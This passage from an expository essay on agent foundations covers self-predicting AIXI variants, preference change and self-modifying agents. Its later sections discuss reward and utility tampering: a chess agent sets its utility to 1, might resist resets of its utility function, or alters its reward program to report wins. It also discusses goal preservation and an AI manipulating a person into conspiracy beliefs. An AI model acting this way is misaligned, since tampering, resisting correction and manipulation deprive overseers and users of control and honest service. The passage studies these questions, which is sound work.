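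Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter count this in favor of reflective AIXI, because nobody has proved that exact AIXI is limit-computable, although near-optimal versions of it are. They think reflective AIXI's serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

All the agents also have to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and agents that share one have in effect agreed in advance on how to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players. They think it is more sensible when an agent predicts itself, because one agent uses the oracle to model both itself and its environment.

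### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI is one of its own hypotheses, but it still plans its future actions instead of predicting them. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture over environments, ρ, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies, ζ, which it updates on its own actions. At each step it takes the action a with the highest value of:

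Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(ζ, hae) ]

This is the value equation of the standard model with ζ in place of π in the last term. The agent chooses only its current action and predicts its later actions from its record of past ones. Since it chose those past actions in the same way, ζ can learn to predict that the agent will keep choosing well. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning may be similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

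Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. They gave no example of a policy class that satisfies this, but Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed one using reflective oracles. Another assumption is, roughly, that the gap between the best the agent could achieve and what it expects to achieve is not much larger after an action it would not normally take than after its usual actions.

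Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example in which it fails. An agent that swims well is on one island and wants to reach another. Arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will swim once it is in the water, it values the jump at 0.4 and stays where it is. It would swim if it jumped, because swimming would then be the better action, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. AIXI would jump, because it plans the jump and the swim together.

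Planning a few more steps ahead would solve this example but not the general problem. For any fixed number of steps, Meulemans and colleagues constructed an environment in which an agent that plans that far ahead, and relies on its self-forecast afterwards, does not converge to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. The construction depends on a suitable choice of reference computer for the prior. The result applies to Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes of hypotheses would violate their assumption. The agent has a grain of truth, so its predictions become accurate in the long run, but this does not guarantee good choices. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the failure by letting the number of steps grow without limit over the agent's life.

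Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will act almost optimally if it is almost certain that it will keep following its own decision method. Wyeth later marked the proof as broken, because the agent can still undervalue actions it does not take, and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### One belief about agent and world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself and the environment separate. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents combine them. As in joint AIXI, a single mixture ρ predicts both actions and percepts. Each hypothesis in the mixture is a "universe" that generates the agent's behaviour as well as everything else. The grain-of-truth property now requires ρ to give some weight to the true universe, meaning the real environment combined with the agent's real policy. If it does, the agent's forecasts of both its percepts and its actions converge to the truth.

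This requirement differs from the usual one because the agent's policy depends on its prior weights and planning method, so changing either also changes the universe that the agent has to predict. Reflective oracles provide a class of universes that meets the requirement. Meulemans and colleagues also developed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and proved that such inductors exist. A reflective universal inductor is a mixture over machines that can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts, with questions such as "After history h, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?"

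A reflective oracle may assign any output to a machine that never finishes, while the inductor, like AIXI's original prediction method, gives such machines no influence on its forecast. In exchange, all agents that use the inductor must share one prior. They can also query the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

Combining the beliefs makes a difference when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 3. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Causal decision theorists reply that neither player's choice affects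 the other's, and that a player gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues answer that this treats the choice as an intervention from outside the world, when the agent's deliberation is part of the world and happens in the copy too. Philosophers have argued over this case for decades, and a better model of prediction does not settle it, because both sides can agree on what the copy will do.

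It is also unclear how much the combined mixture differs from Self-AIXI's separate ones. Wyeth argues that if they all consist of machines with the same reflective oracle, the combined distribution and the product of the separate ones agree up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can then more or less learn that it is embedded, and an agent with a combined mixture can learn that it is not. The two agents still start from different assumptions, which a long history can outweigh but which could easily determine the outcome of a game played only once.

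### Changing conduct and a fixed goal

An agent whose preferences may change needs to predict what it will do after they change. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Its record of past lapses doesn't help, because it assumes it will carry out whatever it plans. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but replaces the prediction with a plan when it chooses what to do, as does the embedded Bayesian agent that plans without a limit.

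Agents that plan only one step ahead do use the forecast. Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines one-step planning with a single mixture over reflective-oracle machines. If these machines can also describe the process that corrupts the agent's actions, the agent learns to predict the actions it actually takes, including corrupted ones. Wyeth also assumes that the corruption always has some small chance of producing any action, so that the agent sees what happens even after actions it rarely chooses.

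The dial robot illustrates the difference. Suppose its planner scores every day by setting T, but its machinery makes coffee whenever the dial is at C, whatever the planner chooses. On the first day, a visitor offers it a gift worth 2 for turning the dial to C. A robot that plans like AIXI intends to make tea on the other four days, so it expects 2 + 4 = 6 from turning the dial. Five days of tea would give it only 5, so it turns the dial. A robot that has learnt from earlier weeks how it behaves at C expects only 2, because coffee is worth 0 by setting T, so it leaves the dial alone.

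So an agent can learn from its history that its conduct is changing, if it has a grain of truth and uses its self-forecast when it chooses. But this is a long-run guarantee, and a finite bound on total error still allows one serious mistake. A robot that has never seen its dial turn may fail to foresee the first turn. The forecast also covers actions, not preferences. The robot can predict that it will make coffee, but the forecast contains no θ to show whether it will want coffee or its machinery will have failed.

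In the model of Meulemans and colleagues, the reward is a fixed function of the percept, so what the agent maximises does not change. Even if the agent predicts that it will later pursue something else, it judges the results by that same function. The evaluation comes from outside the agent, as it does for Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues list as an open problem how an embedded agent could safely modify its own goals.

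*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories instead of the sum of rewards. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, the agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

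The utility function also has to cover histories that break off, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end means death, with no further reward, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the end instead means that the hypothesis is incomplete, the agent could assume the worst possible continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 1, the risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the modeller treats the missing part of the history.

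If the dial robot's percepts report the dial's position, this version of AIXI can use either of the robot's two scoring rules, which score each day by that day's setting or every day by setting T. Both rules are continuous functions because they depend on only five days, so Wyeth and Hutter's result guarantees an optimal policy for each. The modeller still has to choose between them.

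## Is a changing preference only a fixed preference over a larger state?

A defender of the standard model can describe the dial robot with a single utility function over both drinks and dial positions. On this view, the robot appears to have two utility functions only because the modeller left the dial out of the outcomes. Turning the dial changes a fact about the world, as filling the kettle does, but it doesn't change the larger function.

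The same method works for any preference state θ. If a model has a world state s and a changing θ, the modeller can treat the pair (s, θ) as the state and let a single utility function depend on both. Under this description, a man who drinks beer at twenty and wine at fifty has always preferred to drink beer when young and wine when middle-aged.

Carroll and colleagues proved that a changing preference can always be rewritten as a fixed preference over a larger state. They take a decision problem in which θ can change, and any rule U that gives a number to a complete history of states, preference states and actions. From these they construct an ordinary Markov decision process (the standard model of step-by-step choice) with one fixed reward function and the same best policies. Each state in the new process contains everything that has happened so far. The reward is 0 at every step except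 the last, when it equals U of the whole history. The dial robot would work for five days and then receive a single reward that depended on what it made and where the dial stood each day. If U scores each day by that day's θ, the new state need only combine the original state with the current θ.

A fixed function can represent any change in preferences, so nobody can refute the argument with a counterexample. The argument also has a methodological appeal, because a theorist who can say "her tastes changed" whenever a prediction fails has a theory that rules out nothing.

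### Tastes as skills

In economics, the best-known version of this argument is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), which proposes that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. In its model, households value the goods they buy only as inputs to "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, which they produce from those goods, time and skill. The utility function over commodities is fixed, but experience changes how much of a commodity an hour or a purchase yields, and therefore what the commodity costs.

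The more good music people hear, the more they want. Stigler and Becker explain this familiar observation by a stock of "music capital" that grows with listening. If an hour yields one unit of appreciation for a novice and two for an experienced listener, a listener who gains experience needs half an hour per unit instead of an hour, so he consumes more units. He spends more hours on music only if he consumes more than twice as many units as before.

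With heroin, each use instead reduces the user's capital for producing "euphoria" later. Suppose each dose once gave one unit of euphoria and now gives half a unit. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight needs sixteen doses instead of ten. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes have not changed. Stigler and Becker conclude that addiction results from a demand that responds little to price, whereas most people think addiction causes that demand. They also predict that taxes on harmfully addictive goods will mostly take money from addicts and do little to reduce consumption.

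They give similar accounts of habit, advertising and fashion. Older people adapt less to a changed economy because they have fewer years to recover the cost of learning new skills. Fashionable clothes produce social distinction, which is scarce, so when some people dress better, others have to spend more to keep up.

Stigler and Becker treat fixed tastes as an unproved thesis about the world, to be judged by how much it explains, and they call appeals to changing tastes "a convenient crutch". But they also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and the lack of one is a serious gap in their theory. Whatever makes an hour of Mozart productive for one person and not for his neighbour has much the same role in the theory as a difference in taste would.

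Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) reply in *Preference Change* that models with changing preferences are usually more general, since they include fixed preferences as a special case. The advantage of fixed tastes would then have to be simplicity, but Stigler and Becker's account of heroin is not especially simple. It needs euphoria, a stock of capital for producing it, and a demand that hardly responds to price. Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences are presumably stored, so it would be surprising if the drug changed none of them. That is good evidence that heroin changes something in the user, but Stigler and Becker agree and call what changes capital. The evidence does not settle whether the altered tissue held a taste or a capacity for enjoyment.

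Dietrich and List have a more general objection, which Strohmaier and Messerli endorse. To keep preferences fixed and explain every apparent change as new information, a theorist has to describe outcomes very finely and assume the agent has beliefs and preferences about all of them. That requires more beliefs and preferences than an agent could plausibly have.

In Stigler and Becker's terms, the robot's dial is a piece of equipment. The robot wants satisfaction, and the dial produces more of it per day when set to C, so the robot should turn it to C at once. Stigler and Becker similarly say that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the drug's effects is better off than if someone had stopped him. This follows only if the same function is the right measure of his life before and after he takes the drug, which someone who thinks that heroin changes people's values would deny.

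### Hunger and the setpoint

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, and few people would say that the animal's values change over lunch. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain the difference with a fixed aim. They represent the animal's body as a point H in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The ideal point is the setpoint, H*. The "drive" D measures how far H is from H*, and an outcome that moves the body by K has the reward:

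r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose glucose is the only quantity and D is the square of the distance, one of the forms their formula allows. A meal that adds one unit of glucose is then worth 16 − 9 = 7 to an animal four units short, 1 to an animal one unit short, and −1 to an animal already at its setpoint. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same formula to salt, which is rewarding to a deprived animal and punishing to one at its setpoint.

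Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the setpoint. If time passes in steps, the proof takes one line. Writing D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at each step, the total reward is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

No policy can alter the starting drive D₀, so the policy with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. If γ is 1, all the terms between the first and last drives cancel, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would score as well as one that ate regularly. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep their bodies stable.

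The model also explains why animals prepare for changes they can predict. In an earlier experiment, animals received the same cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because it reduced their total deviation. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024).

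The fixed preference is convincing here because experimenters can measure glucose and temperature without knowing what the animal prefers, and because closeness to H* explains why the value of food varies as it does. Carroll and colleagues agree that not wanting breakfast right after eating it is a doubtful case of changed preferences. They add that excluding such cases requires a way to separate satiation from preference, which current methods of learning people's preferences from their behaviour do not provide.

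The robot's dial, however, is more like H* than like H. Suppose an animal four units short of glucose could change its own setpoint. If it set H* to its present glucose level, its drive would fall from 16 to 0 without any food, though it would still be four units short by the old setpoint. Adding H* to the state does not help, because the modeller still has to decide which setpoint to measure the distance from.

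### Cartesian world models

The loop of actions and percepts had no separate place for an internal state. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an online essay on agent foundations, adds one. It keeps the boundary between agent and environment and describes the two sides with seven components:

- E, the possible states of the environment
- O, the observations the agent could receive
- I, the agent's possible internal states
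- A, the actions it can take
- observe, which gives the probability of each observation in a given environment
- orient, which gives the probability of each next internal state, given the latest observation and the current internal state
- execute, which gives the probability of each next state of the environment, given the current one and the action

An agent in internal state i chooses an action a. The function execute then gives a new environment e′, observe gives an observation o of e′, and orient gives the agent's next internal state i′.

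This lets the robot's dial turn even though the dial is on the agent's side of the boundary. The robot can still act only on the environment, but it can press a button on the wall and see a light flash, and orient can then move the dial to C. The model therefore covers preferences that change through experience, but not a change caused by a rock hitting the dial. The essay concedes that the boundary is part of the model and not of the world.

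The utility function can depend on any of the four sets. A machine that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible has a utility over E. One that cares only about inner peace has a utility over I, one that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality has a utility over O, and one that only wants to twitch has a utility over A. Many agents combine sets. For example, a person who values both the state of the world and her own happiness has a utility over E and I.

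The essay also defines conditional utility functions, which look better suited to changing preferences. An ordinary utility function takes a state or an action and returns a number, while a conditional one takes a state and returns a utility function. For example, "Imprinting-bot" tries to imitate the first thing it sees, so its first observation determines what it will value. The robot's conditional function would take the dial's position and return the utilities for that setting.

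As the essay itself points out, a function that takes an internal state and returns a utility function over actions is equivalent to an ordinary utility function over pairs of internal states and actions. Both give a number for each state and action, so I → (A → ℝ) contains the same information as I × A → ℝ, where ℝ is the set of real numbers. The conditional function is therefore a fixed utility function over state-action pairs, written in a different notation. This matters because the essay expresses the hope that conditional agents would be safer than agents with ordinary utility functions, and it describes the implications as still confusing.

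It does sketch a solution, in which the agent could be required to treat whatever it conditions on as certain, as a Bayesian treats an observation she has made. A robot at T would then judge everything by T's function, without considering whether another position would give higher utilities. This restores the difference between the two kinds of agent by restricting how the agent plans, while the utilities in the table remain the same for both.

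### Two fixed functions for one robot

The robot's two scoring rules, "Tea, whatever the dial says" and "whatever the dial favours that day", are both fixed utility functions over the larger state, though the first ignores the dial. Describing preferences over the larger state therefore doesn't determine which rule to use. With the dial starting at T, the rules score three of the robot's plans as follows.

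| Plan for the five days | Tea, whatever the dial says | Whatever the dial favours that day |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea every day | 5 | 5 |
| Make tea once, turn the dial, make coffee three times | 1 | 7 |
| Turn the dial, make coffee four times | 0 | 8 |

The two functions assign the same value to each day as long as the dial stays at T, but they rank turning the dial differently. With n days left, making tea every day is worth n by either function, while turning the dial and then making coffee is worth 2(n − 1) by the second function and 0 by the first. Turning the dial is therefore better by the second function whenever more than two days remain.

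A robot that follows the essay's rule for conditional agents fits neither column. It leaves the dial alone at T but makes coffee if it finds the dial at C, whereas a robot that wants tea whatever the dial's setting would still make tea. A defender of fixed preferences can represent this robot too, by adding a strong dislike of turning the dial, worth −10, to the second function. Turning the dial and making coffee four times is then worth −10 + 8 = −2, so the robot stays with tea. If the robot turns out to stop visitors from touching the dial as well, the defender can replace the dislike of turning the dial with a dislike of the dial moving at all.

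Carroll and colleagues' theorem guarantees that another repair is always possible, but each one is made only after the behaviour it explains. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of Alice, who cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. A theorist can still describe her as caring only about her own observations, by supposing that she intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulator.

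So redescription can represent any change in the robot's preferences without determining which fixed function is the robot's own. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument more generally. When θ is part of the state, each step involves two preference states, θₜ before the action and θₜ₊₁ after it, and they may evaluate the step differently. The natural reading, that θₜ should score step t, is real-time evaluation, the rule in the right-hand column. A modeller who adopts it just because θ is in the state has made a substantive choice without defending it. If the modeller leaves open which θ should score the step, putting θ in the state has not settled how to evaluate it. Putting θ in the state may also hide some of the options. A person can have views about times when her preferences will be different, such as a strong objection now to being happily manipulated later. Carroll and colleagues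 keep θ separate so that they can write down such evaluations.

They also doubt that the structure of a decision problem could ever determine the right function. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will then be glad of it. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired, and she will be glad too. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana, but the two problems have the same states, actions and rewards.

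The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had earlier found a similar pair of cases, which *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) discusses. Someone excited about an expensive holiday can book it tonight or wait until morning, when there is a 50% chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. Someone at a market who thinks nothing there is worth buying can ignore the hawkers, or listen to them and have a 50% chance of being talked into a purchase. It seems sensible to wait in the first case and to refuse to listen in the second. Yet the two decision trees are identical, with waiting and listening in the same place. Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that people also have preferences about the kind of agent they become along the way, such as a preference not to be impulsive.

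A defender of fixed preferences can accept this and add impulsiveness to the state. Carroll and colleagues also grant that their examples depend partly on an incomplete description. But the fixed function then depends on the extra details, and somebody has to know which ones matter before writing it down.

Possibilities the agent has not foreseen are also a problem for this view. Cadilhac and colleagues imagine a woman who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. She tries a soup with turmeric, loves it, and now prefers it to any fish. Her old preferences could not have ranked this soup, because she didn't know about turmeric. A modeller who does know about it can include it from the start, but the resulting function belongs to the modeller more than to her. *Values* points out that learning can even make an agent's old utility function meaningless, if the function refers to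 things that are no longer in the agent's picture of the world.

### Models in which preferences change

If θ really changes, a theory of it should explain what makes it change and what it becomes. Richard Bradley's model, which Strohmaier and Messerli summarise, gives every proposition a degree of belief and a degree of desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If the traveller rates a sunny trip to the coast at 10 and a rainy one at 2, and thinks each equally likely, the trip has a desirability of 6. A forecast that lowers the chance of sun to a quarter reduces this to 4. If she instead loses her taste for sunbathing and rates the sunny trip at 4, with sun and rain still equally likely, it falls to 3. The forecast changes a belief and the loss of taste is a fundamental preference change, but the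 same rule determines how each affects the rest of her attitudes. The model starts from a shift in some belief or desire, whatever its source, so it does not explain why she stopped enjoying the sun.

Sven Ove Hansson's logical model also doesn't explain what causes a preference to change. Given one new preference, it finds the complete ordering that includes that preference and differs least from the old ordering. Cadilhac and colleagues don't address causes either. They study how an agent should fit a new preference in with its old ones.

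In Dietrich and List's model, preferences change because properties of the options start or stop motivating the person. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student called Paris, who is choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor, physics has a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. Paris ranks a great professor above mathematics and mathematics above neither. When both properties motivate her, she prefers medicine to physics and physics to biology. If she stops caring who teaches her, physics comes first and the other two tie. If neither property motivates her, she is indifferent between all three.

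Dietrich and List's weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties, never changes. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this excludes some changes that seem possible. If Paris ranked every set that included mathematics below having no motivating property, no shift in her motivation could make her prefer physics to medicine. They also argue that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference and that the changing preferences derive from it, so the model does not describe fundamental change. That seems right. Dietrich and List argued that people's fundamental preferences change, but their model has one fixed ordering and a changing set of motivating properties, and that set plays much the same part as the robot's dial.

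In Strohmaier and Messerli's own proposal, experiences trigger preference change. An experience favours some new preference and has an intensity. Each existing preference has a degree of commitment, which is how hard it is to dislodge. The person's preferences change if the intensity is greater than her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up. She then moves to the new ordering that sacrifices the least commitment.

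In the example, Doyle and Paris both prefer medicine to physics and experience a patient's death in the same way. The experience favours physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches to physics because his commitment to medicine is 6, while Paris stays in medicine because hers is 8. Neither learned anything new from the death, since both already knew that patients die.

Commitment is different from strength of desire. Almost everyone would rather have $1,010 in the bank than $1,000. Few people would go to much trouble for the difference, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse the preference. A fickle lover, by contrast, has a strong desire that is easy to change.

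The proposal's weak point is measurement. Researchers have to put intensity and commitment on a common scale, and measure intensity without looking at whether the person's preferences changed. Otherwise they can always say afterwards that Doyle's commitment must have been below 7. Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge the difficulty and suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as an approximate measure of its intensity. If that worked, the model would give the robot's dial a law of motion, under which the dial stays in place against any push below a certain force. A defender of one fixed utility function could accept the same law, because a planner has to predict where θ will go whichever function it maximises.

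## Would an agent choose to change its own preferences?

An experience can change a person's preferences whether or not she agrees to it, but a robot that can modify its own preferences can choose whether to do so. The best-known argument about that choice is from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. If an agent changes its goals, its later actions will serve the new goals, and this is nearly always a loss by the goals it has when it decides.

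*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Smaller changes can also be losses. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro accepted that three kinds of agent would change their utility functions. All three can exist because a utility function has to be stored somewhere in the world.

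- An agent might value something about the stored function itself. If its utility is the length of time for which the function inside it has the value zero, it does best by overwriting that function.
- An agent that is short of memory might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use.
- An agent in a conflict might give itself a taste for revenge and let its opponents see this, so that they believe its threats.

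The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how its altered self will behave. Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and showed that it fails if either assumption is false.

### Actions that also choose the next agent

In their model, as in Orseau and Ring's model of an agent that rewrites itself, the agent chooses its next policy along with each ordinary action. Their agent picks the policy by name. In a second version, the agent instead picks its next utility function and then follows the best policy for that function. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks the policy or utility function it already has.

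The action has to contain a name for a policy because it could not contain the policy itself. A policy gives an action for every possible history, and histories record the policies chosen so far. So if the agent could choose among all N policies, there would be at least N histories. With even two possible actions at each history, there would then be at least 2ᴺ policies. This is a contradiction, because 2ᴺ is greater than N even when N is infinite. Some policies must therefore lack names. If the names are computer programs, for example, the agent can select only policies that some program carries out. Everitt and colleagues proved that a modeller can always add a name for an optimal policy, so the missing names need not prevent the agent from choosing one.

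The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any available modification at any time. If an agent this powerful does not modify itself, a weaker one will not either. Everitt and colleagues also assume "modification independence", meaning that neither the belief ρ nor any utility function depends on the record of past modifications. The world therefore responds only to the agent's actions in it, and the agent has no built-in dislike of rewriting itself. They did not want to add such a dislike because some rewrites are useful, for example a faster program that makes the same choices. It would be hard to write a penalty that exempted only changes of this kind.

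### Three value functions

Suppose that after history h the policy π takes the world action a and makes some change to the agent. Let u′ and π′ be the utility function and policy that the agent has after the change, and let u be the utility function it has at the moment of evaluation. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value π:

Hedonistic: V(π, h) = E[ u′(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ]

Ignorant: V(π, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π, hae) ]

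Realistic: V(π, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ · V(π′, hae) ]

The ignorant and realistic equations use the same u however far ahead the agent looks, while the hedonistic equation uses u′, which can be different at every step. The ignorant equation is the value equation of the Cartesian model, and an agent would naturally use it if its designers had never considered self-modification.

| Agent | Utility function that judges a future step | Policy assumed to act at that step |
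|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force by then | The present one |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one in force by then |

The hedonistic agent uses real-time evaluation. The other two use current-utility evaluation, meaning they judge all future outcomes by the utility function they have now. Everitt and colleagues measure each agent's performance by its initial utility function, u₁, assuming that u₁ expresses what its designers wanted.

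### What the three agents do

A hedonistic agent will change its utility function if it can find one that is easier to satisfy. The easiest possible function gives every history a utility of 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that adopting this function at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else it does, because its total utility is then 1/(1 − γ), the most any history can be worth. The result would be the same if the agent also foresaw its change of policy.

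One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that it can type a command that sets its own utility to 1. Once it has done so, it has no reason to play well. It might care only about surviving and keeping anyone from resetting its utility function, which would make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off. The exact conditions for each outcome are unknown. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares such behaviour to that of rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre, which pressed a lever for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep.

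The dial has only two settings, so a hedonistic robot cannot give itself a perfect score. It turns the dial to C on the first day and makes coffee on the other four, scoring 8 instead of the 5 it would get from making tea. If the dial had a third setting at which every activity was worth 2, the robot would choose it and then have no reason to make one drink rather than the other.

According to the theorem about ignorant agents, such an agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they change the agent at one step. Its value equation assumes that π will keep choosing the actions no matter which policy the agent adopts, and nothing else in the equation depends on the change. So the agent may or may not modify itself, and it may well damage itself by accident.

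An ignorant robot at T would not turn its dial on purpose. That would use up a day, and since the robot assumes it would make tea on the other four, it expects 4 instead of 5. But suppose it has two equally good recipes for tea, one of which also knocks the dial to C. It expects five days of tea from either recipe, so it may choose the one that moves the dial. If it does, it makes tea once and then coffee for four days, which is worth 1 instead of 5 by setting T. The robot that turned its dial in exchange for a visitor's gift made the same mistake, since it planned to go on making tea.

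A realistic robot avoids that recipe because it predicts that the recipe would lead to coffee. It also leaves the dial alone. If it turned the dial on the first day, it would make coffee on the other four, and the whole week would be worth 0 under setting T. Making tea every day is worth 5 under the same setting.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem extends this to any number of modifications. Suppose the agent's first policy, π₁, has the highest realistic value, and modification independence holds. Then at every step the agent reaches, its current policy chooses an action that is as good, measured by u₁, as the one π₁ would have chosen.

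The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's policies have chosen optimally so far, and the agent could now adopt a successor that would respond badly to some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of adopting the successor. The agent could take the same action in the world and adopt π₁ instead, which would be worth strictly more. An optimal policy never picks the worse of two options, so the agent will not adopt the flawed successor. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

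Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent does well by u₁ almost by definition, since its value function measures u₁. The theorem also shows that the agent will continue to do well after rewriting itself many times. The agent may still adopt a different program that chooses equally well, though an ideal agent never needs to modify itself. Everitt and colleagues also show that a single unchanging policy could do anything in the world that a series of self-rewriting policies does.

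Some of these distinctions appeared earlier in an online discussion. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compared agents that judge the future by their present utility function, by the one in force at each moment, or by the one they will have at the end. In the dial example, an agent of the last kind would be content to make coffee for four days at setting T and turn the dial on the fifth, since it scores the whole week by the final setting and gets 8. Heinisch preferred evaluation by the utility function in force at each moment, but granted that such an agent would become a simpleton that always takes the same action to get perfect utility, if the later gain outweighed the immediate loss. One reader objected that it would also try to bring about utility functions that are easy to satisfy. Another proposed what was in effect the realistic agent, describing it as a set of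 agents, one for each utility function, that play a game with one another.

### Hibbard's earlier proof

Hibbard had already proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that also chooses its next policy along with each action and judges the future by its present utility function. Such an agent will never change its policy if its discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or alter its program, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement.

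Hibbard's result depends heavily on the last condition, which settles ties in favour of staying the same. Hibbard thought this reasonable, since an agent has no reason to make the effort of rewriting itself without gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference between changing and staying the same, so the rule protects it completely. Without the rule, it might choose the recipe that knocks the dial. The 2016 theorem shows that the agent's choices remain optimal however it settles ties. This is a stronger safety guarantee because it covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard's result shows only that one of them is safe.

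Hibbard also argues that an agent can improve its beliefs without ever changing its policy. A better way to predict the world would not look better to the agent in advance, because the agent would have to evaluate it using its present predictions. But the agent can still learn by comparing predictions with its past experience, and this needs no self-modification because its policy takes the whole history as input.

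### The conditions of the theorem

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. The realistic robot could adopt a policy of smashing the kettle on any day after it has made coffee at setting T. This flaw has no effect on the robot's expected utility, because it never chooses to make coffee at T. But if a fault in its arm made it brew coffee there once, the robot would then smash the kettle. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and always finds the best option. Agents that reason imperfectly may lose this guarantee, and even small errors can then accumulate.

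Modification independence excludes some ordinary situations. If a visitor offers the realistic robot a gift worth 6 for turning its dial, the robot accepts, since 6 is more than the 5 it would get from tea. The robot still judges everything by its present utility function, but the change itself now brings a benefit. *rational agents have universal drives* describes a similar case, in which a very poor system accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

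The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts that function takes as input. A realistic chess agent would not set its utility to 1, because it would then win fewer games. But if its utility is the reward reported by the chess program, it might alter that program to report wins. To avoid this problem, Omohundro defined utility in terms of what happens in the world. Editing its stored count of wins helps a robot that wants a higher count, but not one that wants to win games.

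Hibbard developed this idea by computing utility from the agent's learned model of the environment. In one example, the agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if its previous action matched a variable in the environment. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. The agent could fake its own observations, but it would then lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it has no reason to. This protection depends on the agent needing information from its observations, and in a fully predictable world it would no longer need any once it had learned an accurate model.

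### Causal diagrams

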